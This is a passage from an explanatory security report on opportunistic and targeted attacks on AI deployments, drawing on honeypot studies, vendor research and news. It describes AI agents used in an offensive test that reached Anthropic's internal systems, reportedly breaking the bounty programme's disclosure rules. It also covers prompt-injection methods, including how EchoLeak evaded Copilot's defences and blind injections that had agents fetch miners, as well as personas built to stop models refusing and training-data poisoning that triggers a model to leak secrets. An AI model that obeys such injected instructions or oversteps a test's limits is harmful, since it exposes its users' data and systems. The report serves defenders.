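Estimates also differ on how many exposed servers lack a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login gate. Some of the other 98% may still be protected, because a web application can show its front page to anyone but require a password before it does anything, and a test for an HTTP login gate could miss that.

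Hou and colleagues tested how servers respond to requests sent without logging in. Servers running Open WebUI or Gradio, two products that provide web pages for using models, answered fewer than 0.1% of these requests. Ollama servers answered far more, though the share is over 35% in the paper's abstract and over 10% in its introduction. These are shares of requests, not of servers, and an open server can fail to answer for reasons other than requiring a login. Even so, the products differ so much that a single percentage for all exposed AI servers means little. Ollama has no login of its own, so it is safest to assume that a reachable Ollama server is open unless somebody has put a proxy in front of it.

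### What the decoys recorded

Five studies between late 2025 and the end of 2026 recorded scanning with honeypots, decoys that imitated AI servers. The table gives the size of each study. Zenity Labs' total counts only requests that checked for a live server or read the model list.

| Study | What the decoys imitated | Period | Requests | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 64 in two campaigns |
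| Zenity Labs | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe, OpenClaw | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | about 91,000 | over 1,400 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 14 services on one server | eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 | 2,342 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama, on four decoys | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 | 2,793 |
| Lenhard | Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, on 14 decoys | four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 | 11,312 |

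Three of the five come from vendors. GreyNoise sells data about internet scanning, Zenity sells security for AI agents, and Lenhard's company, Vectoral, built its decoys to collect data for its fraud-detection product. All three stand to gain from alarming totals, but their results broadly match those of the two academic teams.

Elzer and colleagues put two decoys in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other remembered what a visitor had already asked, kept its model list consistent and could do arithmetic. Neither ran a real model, so the team added delays measured on real Ollama servers, including almost a minute for loading a new model. Hammouchi and Lenzini's server imitated several products as well as the commercial interfaces of companies such as OpenAI. It answered everything from stored replies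 and never executed anything a visitor sent.

The studies' most consistent finding is that most requests were for basic information about the server. In OllamaDrama, 79% of requests were for model or version information. In Lenhard's data, model lists, version checks and health checks made up 76.5%. On Hammouchi and Lenzini's server, requests for the model list and the front page alone made up 64%. The three teams used different decoys in different places, so their agreement is good evidence that this pattern holds for exposed AI servers generally.

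The studies also found that visitors arrive quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini's server received its first probes within hours, though it had not been advertised. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 addresses were contacting them each day.

A few sources produce most of the volume. Two addresses sent 80,469 of the sessions GreyNoise recorded in eleven days. In Zenity Labs' data, one address sent 2,619 greetings to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 different keys. One address sent 63,690 requests to OllamaDrama's simpler decoys, more than a fifth of everything the study recorded. A large total may therefore come from one badly written script.

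Counting addresses instead of requests is still an unreliable way to estimate how many operators are scanning. In OllamaDrama, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys and 8% contacted all four. An operator who sweeps the whole internet from a single address should reach all four. Elzer and colleagues conclude that either few operators scan at that scale or operators spread the work over many addresses. One of the two campaigns GreyNoise observed may be an example of such spreading. Its traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of it carried the same technical fingerprint, which points to a shared tool. The traffic could have come from 62 people using the same program or one person renting 62 machines.

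Studies differ on how persistent visitors are. On Hammouchi and Lenzini's server, 71% of sources sent one request and never came back. In Elzer and colleagues' OllamaDrama, about two thirds of the pairings of an address with a decoy involved more than one request. Counting methods explain only part of the difference. OllamaDrama counted any second request as a return, even one that followed within seconds, but a source that sent two requests in a row wouldn't be among the 71% either. Hammouchi and Lenzini's server offered 14 services, so it may have attracted more general-purpose scanners that send one request to every port.

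A similar gap appears in the share of visitors who tried to use a model. About 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's data requested generated text, compared with 36% (1,013 of 2,793) in OllamaDrama. Lenhard also recorded many visitors looking for password files or for flaws in WordPress and other software that the decoys didn't run. The share of visitors specifically interested in AI thus depends heavily on what else a decoy appears to be.

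Location also affects how many requests a decoy receives. In OllamaDrama, the simpler cloud decoy received about 1,860 requests a day and the more realistic university one about 240. Dividing the other studies' totals by the number of decoys and days gives about 430 a day for Hammouchi and Lenzini's server and about 1,090 for each of Vectoral's decoys. Since two decoys in a single study differed almost eightfold, the higher figure for late 2026 is not evidence that scanning increased.

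### The limits of honeypot evidence

Some scanners have no malicious intent. Shodan, Censys and academics, for example, have to contact servers to index them. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that a substantial share of their traffic sources belonged to recognised scanning services, and Elzer and colleagues warn against treating all traffic to a decoy as malicious. Harmless and malicious requests can be hard to tell apart. One of the two questions in Censys's own survey asked each model to repeat its prompt, which on someone else's decoy would look like an attempt to extract the operator's instructions.

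GreyNoise judged that the 62 addresses with the common fingerprint probably belonged to researchers or bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in the hope of a reward. They were trying to make servers connect to an outside machine, but they confirmed success through a public service that security testers commonly use. GreyNoise concluded that the two addresses behind the other campaign belonged to a professional attacker compiling a list of targets. They sent only harmless questions, but GreyNoise had previously linked them to attempts to exploit more than 200 vulnerabilities in other software. The campaign that attempted an exploit was therefore probably the less dangerous one, and GreyNoise could only judge this from what the same machines had done elsewhere.

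Zenity Labs used a similar check and found that other security companies had flagged nine of its ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. This is weaker evidence, because an address can be flagged for heavy scanning alone.

A study with few decoys can also miss many of the addresses that send requests. The OllamaDrama decoy with the most visitors received requests from 1,423 of the 2,793 addresses, so that decoy alone would have missed about half of them. Hammouchi and Lenzini used a single server, but they present their deployment as a test of the instrument and make no claims about attackers in general.

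Capable attackers can recognise a decoy, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. Hammouchi and Lenzini list several ways to detect theirs. It can't reason, so a question with a checkable answer exposes it. It replies in milliseconds, where a real model would need seconds. Its stored answers start to repeat, and its encryption certificates may differ from those of the company it imitates. An attacker who sends a command and checks for its effect will find none. The changing sheep riddle suggests that some scanners already run such tests automatically. Censys could discard half of its hosts by counting their services, so attackers can do the same before making contact.

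More realistic decoys don't obviously attract more interest. OllamaDrama's simpler pair of decoys received more than twice as many requests as the realistic pair, from about the same number of addresses. The extra traffic looks like automated retries, which fits scripts that don't distinguish real servers from decoys.

Hammouchi and Lenzini planted fake keys on their server to see whether anyone would steal and use them, and set it up to record long sessions with AI agents. Neither measure produced a result in eight weeks, although the server captured a program for harvesting cloud credentials. They attribute the lack of results to the deployment. Researchers can only detect thieves with planted keys once the keys have reached the places where thieves look for them, and the attackers able to run a long agent session are also the most able to spot a fake and leave.

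A targeted attacker has no reason to contact an anonymous decoy, even a convincing one. Someone who wants a particular bank's documents can look up the bank's machines in an index and send a single version request, which would appear in the bank's logs among thousands of identical requests.

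## What opportunistic attackers do with the servers they find

A scan gives the attacker a list of AI servers that accept requests from anyone. The attacker can use the servers' models, resell access to them, mine cryptocurrency, steal keys, plant or alter models, or pass access to the servers on to another intruder. Some of this takes almost no skill, since anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can send it prompts and change its list of models. Mining and most key theft are harder because the attacker has to get the server to run a program.

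Attackers were already doing this to AI systems by 2024. In the ShadowRay campaign, they exploited exposed Ray control panels, which have no login (CVE-2023-48022). Hammouchi and Lenzini cite the security company Oligo, which called ShadowRay the first known attack campaign against AI workloads.

### Free and resold model access

Using or reselling the models, known as LLMjacking, is the easiest option. An attacker needs only the address of an open inference server. The security company Sysdig points out that, unlike a hosted model, an open server has no usage limits or billing and doesn't tie the use to anyone's account. The owner loses computing time and electricity, and legitimate users may wait longer for answers. Since no bill arrives, the only traces may be unfamiliar requests in the server's log and processors that are busy at odd hours.

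Some of these visitors use the servers to supply the model for their own tools. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who did this with the company's Ollama and LiteLLM decoys between March and May 2026. Two ran autonomous penetration-testing frameworks, which use a model to look for ways into a system. The third ran OpenAI's Codex coding agent, with a persona meant to stop it refusing requests, to work out how websites were built. Sysdig found a similar operator, whose attack tool relied on an open Ollama server.

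Strangers could also run up a bill for the owner of an open Ollama server. Some of the models it lists may be cloud models, which run on Ollama's own machines. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, strangers could use that account without exploiting any flaw. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of open Ollama servers. Rapid7 sent the models no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many servers were signed in, and it found no confirmed case of a stranger using an owner's subscription.

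Abuse of an account with a commercial provider can cost the victim far more than a hijacked local server. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three recent cases: one organisation lost nearly a million dollars, a company that tests AI lost 600,000 dollars in credits through a stolen key, and a software architect received an unexpected bill for 25,000 dollars. Some providers now detect such abuse, log the user out and remove the stored payment card.

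*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business built on exposed AI servers. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, ran decoys in December 2025 and January 2026 and traced a supply chain with three parts. Bots collected the addresses of exposed servers. Machines linked to a website called silver.inc then tried placeholder keys on those servers, listed the models and judged the quality of the answers. Silver.inc sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price, advertising on Discord and Telegram and taking payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to somebody using the alias "Hecker", a name that appeared on the site's administration page.

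The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, on average. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operation either reads public scan results or runs its own scanners. The operation is better described as opportunistic than as targeted, because it tested whatever servers answered and would have moved on from any that required a login. Cohen and Fogel call its activity systematic targeting "rather than opportunistic scanning", but they later write that requiring a login would eliminate "opportunistic attacks from commercial operations like silver.inc".

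The timing doesn't show that silver.inc sold access to any particular hijacked server. An open Ollama server running a free model can't provide access to Claude or GPT, so a shop that offers 30 providers also needs keys or accounts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, calls such resellers "transfer stations" and explains that they would lose money if they bought access at full price and sold it at a discount. Many therefore rely on stolen credentials, including developer accounts taken through phishing or password-stealing malware. Others exploit free sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. So hijacked servers are only one source of supply, and probably a minor one for the most expensive models.

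### Cryptocurrency mining

A cryptocurrency miner earns money from any fast processor, so the attacker doesn't care which model a server runs or who owns it. The difficult part is getting the miner to run. In the LiteLLM attacks that Wiz recorded, the attackers did this through the function for testing tool connections. Their program then deleted its installation files while the miner kept running in memory, which left defenders little to examine on disk.

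On other decoys, the attackers reached an AI agent through blind prompt injection. Once they received a signal that the agent had obeyed, they fetched the next program from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. Hosting the malicious code there kept it out of the application's logs and let them change it at any time. Wiz reports that successful sessions ended with the attackers installing a miner. On a decoy running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, one attacker hid a miner in a folder named like the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator could easily mistake this folder for a normal part of an AI machine.

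Akamai describes attackers who tried to install a program through Ollama's model-creation function. Their installer put the program in in-memory storage, started it and wiped the file, so nothing reached the disk.

The owner pays for the electricity or the cloud machine and gets a slower service. The usual signs are a busy processor and connections to a mining pool, where miners combine their work. Wiz also recommends watching for an AI server that starts a command shell, since this reveals an intrusion however the attacker got in. An intruder who can run a miner can also run other programs, so the owner has to assume that any keys on the machine have been stolen.

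### Stealing keys from a gateway

An attacker who breaks into a single inference server can use its processors and read its files and memory. A gateway is worth more because it holds provider keys, which work from anywhere until somebody revokes them, even after the owner closes the server.

A gateway may also connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets models use outside tools such as databases and code repositories. Wiz found attackers exploiting two flaws in LiteLLM's handling of MCP. Because of the first, CVE-2026-59822, LiteLLM accepted invalid login tokens, even made-up ones, and treated the callers as users without restrictions. The second, CVE-2026-42271, is in the connection-testing function, which runs whatever command the caller supplies. Attackers can combine it with a flaw in the web framework Starlette to run commands without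 logging in.

Attackers' behaviour varied between gateways. On decoys that still had LiteLLM's default master key, they first asked which model was answering. Wiz interprets this as a way to decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's quota or leave.

Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a program built to steal keys from gateways. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying it to the LiteLLM imitation on their decoy, again through the connection-testing function. The program first searches the settings of every running process for about 80 named secrets, starting with LiteLLM's own processes. It also reads the gateway's configuration file and the folders where secrets are usually stored, and identifies about two dozen kinds of key by their format, whatever they are named. It then requests the machine's temporary identity from the cloud provider and uses it to open the company's central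 stores of passwords and keys, which may hold secrets that were never on the gateway.

A second version arrived three days after the first. It kept everything in the first and added ways to collect credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia, the second from two addresses at a hosting company in Germany. Requests from all three senders carried the same unusual software label, which suggests a shared tool, but Hammouchi and Lenzini don't conclude that one person was behind it. The decoy never ran the program, so the capture shows what it was designed to do but not how often it succeeds.

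This program writes the stolen keys into the description of an invented tool, and the gateway returns that description to the attacker as the answer to the original request. Defenders often look for theft by watching for connections from a server to unfamiliar addresses, but the program makes no such connection to deliver the keys. Defenders watching only outbound traffic might see it contact the company's own cloud services, which a gateway may also do in normal operation. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that defenders have to inspect the content of the replies. Wiz also saw attackers return output through a tool description, so the method isn't confined to this program. Other traces may appear in the access records of the central secret stores, or later in the provider's usage figures.

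Attackers look for secrets more often than they try to use models, at least on the decoys run by Lenhard's company. Searches for configuration files, backups and cloud credentials came from 1,362 addresses, while attempts to use a model without permission came from 630. Much of the searching is probably routine scanning that any web server receives, since a file of passwords is valuable on any kind of machine.

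### Planted and altered models

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can download, copy, create and delete models on it, because these functions require no login. Lenhard recorded visitors trying to replace the model a decoy served. Others, in a campaign partly in French, tried to create a new model with a persona that would never refuse a request. In all, 342 IP addresses, about 3% of those the decoys recorded, tampered with model or administration functions.

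The persona mainly benefits the attacker, who gets a more compliant model for later use. A replaced model is more dangerous to the owner. Lenhard notes that an attacker who controls a model's answers can change its tool calls (the instructions it sends to other programs) and so attack its users' machines. A developer whose coding agent relied on the server could run the attacker's commands on a machine that was never exposed to the internet.

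A server can be at risk even if outsiders can't reach it directly. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one way of running NVIDIA's NemoClaw software with Ollama on Windows. A malicious web page could reach Ollama through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a machine on the visitor's own network as part of the attacker's website. The page could then add lasting instructions to a model. The attacker wouldn't need to know who was visiting, so this attack would be opportunistic too.

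Planting a model leaves a clearer trace than using one, because a new model appears in the server's list. A change to an existing model is harder to notice, because the name stays the same and only someone who checks the model's size or modification date is likely to see the difference.

### The signs Rapid7 found

In its scan, Rapid7 checked these lists for signs that strangers had used the servers, and found them on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). Cornelißen gives the main signs and the number of servers with each.

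| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names that suggest a test, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or from throwaway model stores | 1,721 |
| Models named gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Names containing encoded file paths, for example to the system's password file | 55 |

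These counts add up to 7,874, so many servers must have had more than one sign. The first three signs mostly show that somebody tested what a server would do. When a server loads a model from a stranger's machine, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to outside machines. If a marker has the server's address in its name, the stranger also learns which server made the connection.

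Not everyone who left such a sign was a criminal. For example, the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to probable researchers or bug bounty hunters used Ollama's model-download function. The renamed models may be fraudulent, but an owner might choose the name gpt-4o so that an application written for OpenAI's models would work. Rapid7 also warned that exposure statistics should exclude likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

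But the scan would have missed anyone who only sent prompts, since prompts don't change the model list, and anyone who deleted an entry afterwards. So the 54.8% is best read as the share of servers whose lists strangers appear to have altered, and the share that strangers have used could be considerably higher. Some markers dated from June were still there in November, which suggests that the servers' owners rarely checked the lists.

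The 55 servers with encoded file paths give the clearest evidence of attempted theft. The paths pointed to password files, environment settings and Amazon cloud configuration, and on ten servers to Ollama's private key. The method resembles an attack that exploits Probllama, a 2024 flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers ran, so it couldn't say whether anyone had obtained the files. About 40 requests to Lenhard's decoys were likewise attempts to create a model from a system file.

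### How an opportunistic attack becomes a targeted one

An attacker who doesn't want to exploit a server further can sell access to it. The seller needs a way in that will still work when the buyer uses it, and some idea of what the server gives access to. The owner may see only a new account or a dormant program, then nothing until the buyer acts, and the damage depends on what the buyer does.

There is little evidence for such sales of AI servers. Silver.inc sold the use of models, not entry to company networks. Cohen and Fogel recorded a separate campaign that searched for exposed MCP servers and made up 60% of their decoys' traffic by late January 2026. They interpret it as preparation for moving into internal systems, because an MCP server can give access to files, databases and cloud accounts. But probing alone doesn't show that anyone entered those systems or sold a way in. Later in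 the year, nearly a fifth of the addresses in Lenhard's data looked for MCP or other tool servers, although they accounted for only 1.4% of requests.

There is better evidence that serious intruders use the same openings. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. Ransomware groups have good reason to study their victims, as DarkSide did.

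Stolen material makes that study much easier. A key-stealing program might return a gateway's configuration, a database password and a key for a payment service. The configuration may contain the company's name and the addresses of its internal systems, and the payment key suggests the company handles customers' money. Before the theft, the attacker knew only an address and a software version. In terms of Herley's model, a working password to a customer database is a much better sign of a profitable victim than anything a scan can detect from outside.

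Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open Ollama servers. These models convert text into numbers so that a program can search it by meaning, and Rapid7 suspects that many of the servers running them support assistants that search internal documents. An intruder who reaches such documents could learn who a company's customers are, which contracts it is negotiating and which employees approve payments.

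The attack becomes targeted when somebody reads this material and starts work that would be useless against any other victim. A program that tries every stolen key in the same way is still opportunistic, even if the keys give access to something valuable. If the company revokes the keys, the program's operator will probably move on to the next victim. Someone who has read the contracts may send a convincing email to the employee named in them. Revoking keys doesn't erase what an attacker has learned from stolen documents, so the company also has to prepare for attacks that use that information.

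An exposed server that holds nothing of interest can still help an attacker study somebody else they have already chosen to target. In October 2026 the security company Sekoia described an intruder on its decoy running Flowise, a platform that connects language models to company databases, credentials and tools. The intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to use its AI agent to help with further attacks, giving the agent information gathered about real systems to analyse.

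## How a targeted attack on one AI deployment works

Some targeted attacks begin by chance, when an intruder looks through scan results and decides that one victim is worth more effort. In others, the attacker wants something specific from the start and chooses an organisation known to have it. The attacker may want a company's weights or research, an imitation of its model, the data its agent can read, or influence over what its models learn. Each aim requires different knowledge and access, but the stages of the attack are much the same.

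### From choosing the asset to taking it

The attacker first chooses an asset, and this choice determines which people and machines matter. An attacker who wants an AI company's technology might steal a model's weights, which would let them run the model straight away. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the theft of research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These don't give the thief a working model, but the thief can use them in every model they train afterwards. Training takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, so a thief without them can do little with a training recipe except sell it.

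The attacker then studies the organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that defenders ask how complex a secret is, who needs it for their work, where it is kept and whether outsiders could infer it from the product. An attacker needs to know the same things. If only three researchers know a technique, the attacker studies them, but if it is in a shared design document, access to any of a hundred laptops may be enough. A scan can show which version of LiteLLM a company runs, but not which contractor has an administrator's password or which supplier handles the payroll.

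The attacker next looks for the easiest way in, which is often mundane. The experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, staff who fall for a deception, and compromised software packages. The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker already has. RAND (2024), an earlier report on protecting model weights, gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that might cost 500,000 dollars to buy or develop. A state that already has such exploits pays far less to use one again. A defender who estimates an attacker's costs from market prices will therefore overestimate how much those costs deter a state.

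If one route fails, the attacker looks for another into the same organisation instead of moving on to another target as a scanner would. The attacker might also combine routes, using a stolen password to get into an employee's account, a software flaw to gain more privileges there, and an unguarded backup to reach the data.

Once inside, an intruder who wants one particular asset has good reason to avoid detection, because discovery could end the attack before they reach it. Most skilled groups that establish themselves in a victim's network go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. An intruder with that much time can learn what normal activity looks like, or wait for the company to finish training a better model.

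The final stage depends on the asset's size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing the copying, but an important research idea may fit into a few sentences. An attacker who alters an asset instead of copying it may need to change very little, and the owner won't find anything missing.

### Stealing weights or research secrets

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 routes a thief could take to a model's weights. Its 2026 report draws on 20 experts and lists 44 routes to research secrets, most of them carried over from the first list. Both reports group the routes into the same nine categories.

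| Kind of route | To weights (2024) | To research secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Stealing or misusing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Breaking the access controls | 4 | 2 |
| Going around the access controls | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people | 5 | 7 |
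| Total | 38 | 44 |

Only five routes in each list are specific to AI, and some of those are close to ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The rest would be familiar to anyone who protects a bank or a weapons laboratory, and a company that defended only its model would miss them. The counts don't show how often attackers use each route, since "military takeover" and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) each count as one route.

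An attacker stealing a model's weights needs to know where they are stored, which accounts or machines can read them, and how to get a very large file out. RAND's 2024 report mentions one clear and one debatable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing news stories about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in, because both developers had already shared the models with outsiders.

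Research secrets are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop on these secrets worried most about them getting out through people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) mentions a case from October 2026 in which a former OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. A hidden microphone could pick up a research idea, although it could not copy model weights.

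The same article mainly covers the best-documented recent entry into an AI company's internal systems. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme that rewards outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

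Anthropic confirmed the entry but said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours may cover only the route that worked, so both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic said Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations, source code or weights. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, quotes a representative as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic also told the Washington Post it had no evidence of anyone else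 exploiting the flaws.

Cathedral presented the result as a warning to every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both had an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools to the government and to companies, and Anthropic had its reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting.

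How serious the entry was depends on which asset an attacker would have wanted. An attacker seeking model weights would still have been far from reaching them. The meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models are where RAND would expect to find research secrets, though neither side has disclosed whether they contained any technical detail. Salary records could also help with a later stage of an attack by showing a recruiter or briber what each employee earns.

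### Copying a model through its own interface

A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, by using distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The competitor needs to know which of the model's abilities are worth copying and how to write prompts that bring them out, but doesn't need to know anything about the target company's network. For access, it needs a large number of accounts.

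Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of carrying out such attacks on Claude. They allegedly had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities.

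A targeted attacker's prompts differ from a scanner's. Visitors recorded by honeypots mostly sent a greeting or a simple sum to check whether a model was working. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces material for teaching another model to reason. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that DeepSeek could use the grades as the reward signal when training its own model. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

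Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. These services spread requests over many accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. The three campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

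MiniMax also adapted its campaign to changes in its target. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Much of the tooling would work against another provider, and Anthropic says some partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. These campaigns still belong near the targeted end of the scale because the companies chose the model so deliberately.

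All of this comes from Anthropic, which uses it to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", citing account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic also argues that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, but the exchange counts can't establish this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the strong results of two earlier DeepSeek models at least partly to DeepSeek's own improved methods. Fortune (2026) treats the campaigns as allegations and questions where standard industry practice begins.

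### Making a company's agent leak data or act wrongly

An attacker may be able to steal a company's documents through its AI assistant. The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research team Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The attacker needed only to know that a company used Copilot and to have an employee's email address, and the employee didn't have to click on anything.

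The attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The email could sit unread until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot would then retrieve it along with genuine company documents, because it searches for text that resembles the question. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the information, to the attacker.

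Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and Aim Labs found a gap in each. A filter checked emails for instructions to an AI, so the researchers worded theirs as if addressing the human reader. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that could forward a request to somebody else's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which it catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and reported that no customers were affected.

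EchoLeak would also have worked as a mass attack, with the same email sent to thousands of companies. Aim Labs described how an attacker could cover many subjects in one long email to make Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it. An attacker who had studied one company could do better with a short email about a merger that its finance staff were sure to ask Copilot about. They would also know what information to request, whereas a mass attacker has to ask for "sensitive" information in general and sort through the results.

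Making an agent act wrongly takes more knowledge than making it leak data. The attacker has to find out which tools the agent can use, which actions need a person's approval and what a normal request looks like. For example, someone who wanted to redirect a company's payments would need to know that its agent could change a supplier's bank details and to imitate the invoices it usually processes. Wiz recorded blind prompt injections by attackers who knew none of this about their victims, so they could only try instructions that might work on any agent.

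### Corrupting training data or a supplier

The last aim is to change what a company builds or buys. The attacker must know which datasets, software or contractors the company trusts and gain control of one of them, but does not need access to the company itself.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can poison training data cheaply. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the images. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They bought some expired domains to confirm that people were still downloading from them, but did not serve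 harmful images.

This share is small, but earlier research cited in the paper found that similar amounts of poisoned data could change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs. The attack reaches everyone who downloads the dataset, so it is targeted only if the attacker chooses a source that one company depends on, or a change that matters only to that company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more specific version, in which an attacker poisons a company's training data so that the company's own model later gathers research secrets and sends them out when triggered. They call this an emerging risk and cite concern among security staff at leading AI companies.

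Software suppliers are the more established route. RAND's experts considered attacks through software packages feasible for attackers at every level of ability, because AI development relies heavily on open-source code. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

A contractor can also be the weak point. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed this to a contractor, a predictable web address and a guess on the first day. The outsiders used the model without altering anything, but an attacker who wanted to tamper with a supplier's product could get in the same way.

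### The debate over mathematical attacks

Much academic research on attacking AI uses mathematics. A researcher might calculate a gradient, which shows how a model's output would shift with each small change to its input, and use it to find a change that causes a mistake. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers rarely do this in practice. One of their case studies examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's image-based detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

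The recent cases support this view. Cathedral got in through business software, and the outsiders who used Mythos apparently guessed an address. EchoLeak used plain English and a few web links, and the campaigns against Claude used ordinary prompts. Verizon's analysts also concluded that attackers take the easiest route. If so, attackers will calculate gradients only where nothing easier works.

In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that a Proofpoint email filter included its scores in the headers of messages it had checked. They used these scores to train a copy of the filter, then studied the copy to learn which words would help an email get through. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients from openly available models to compute strings of near-nonsense that made those models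 answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen.

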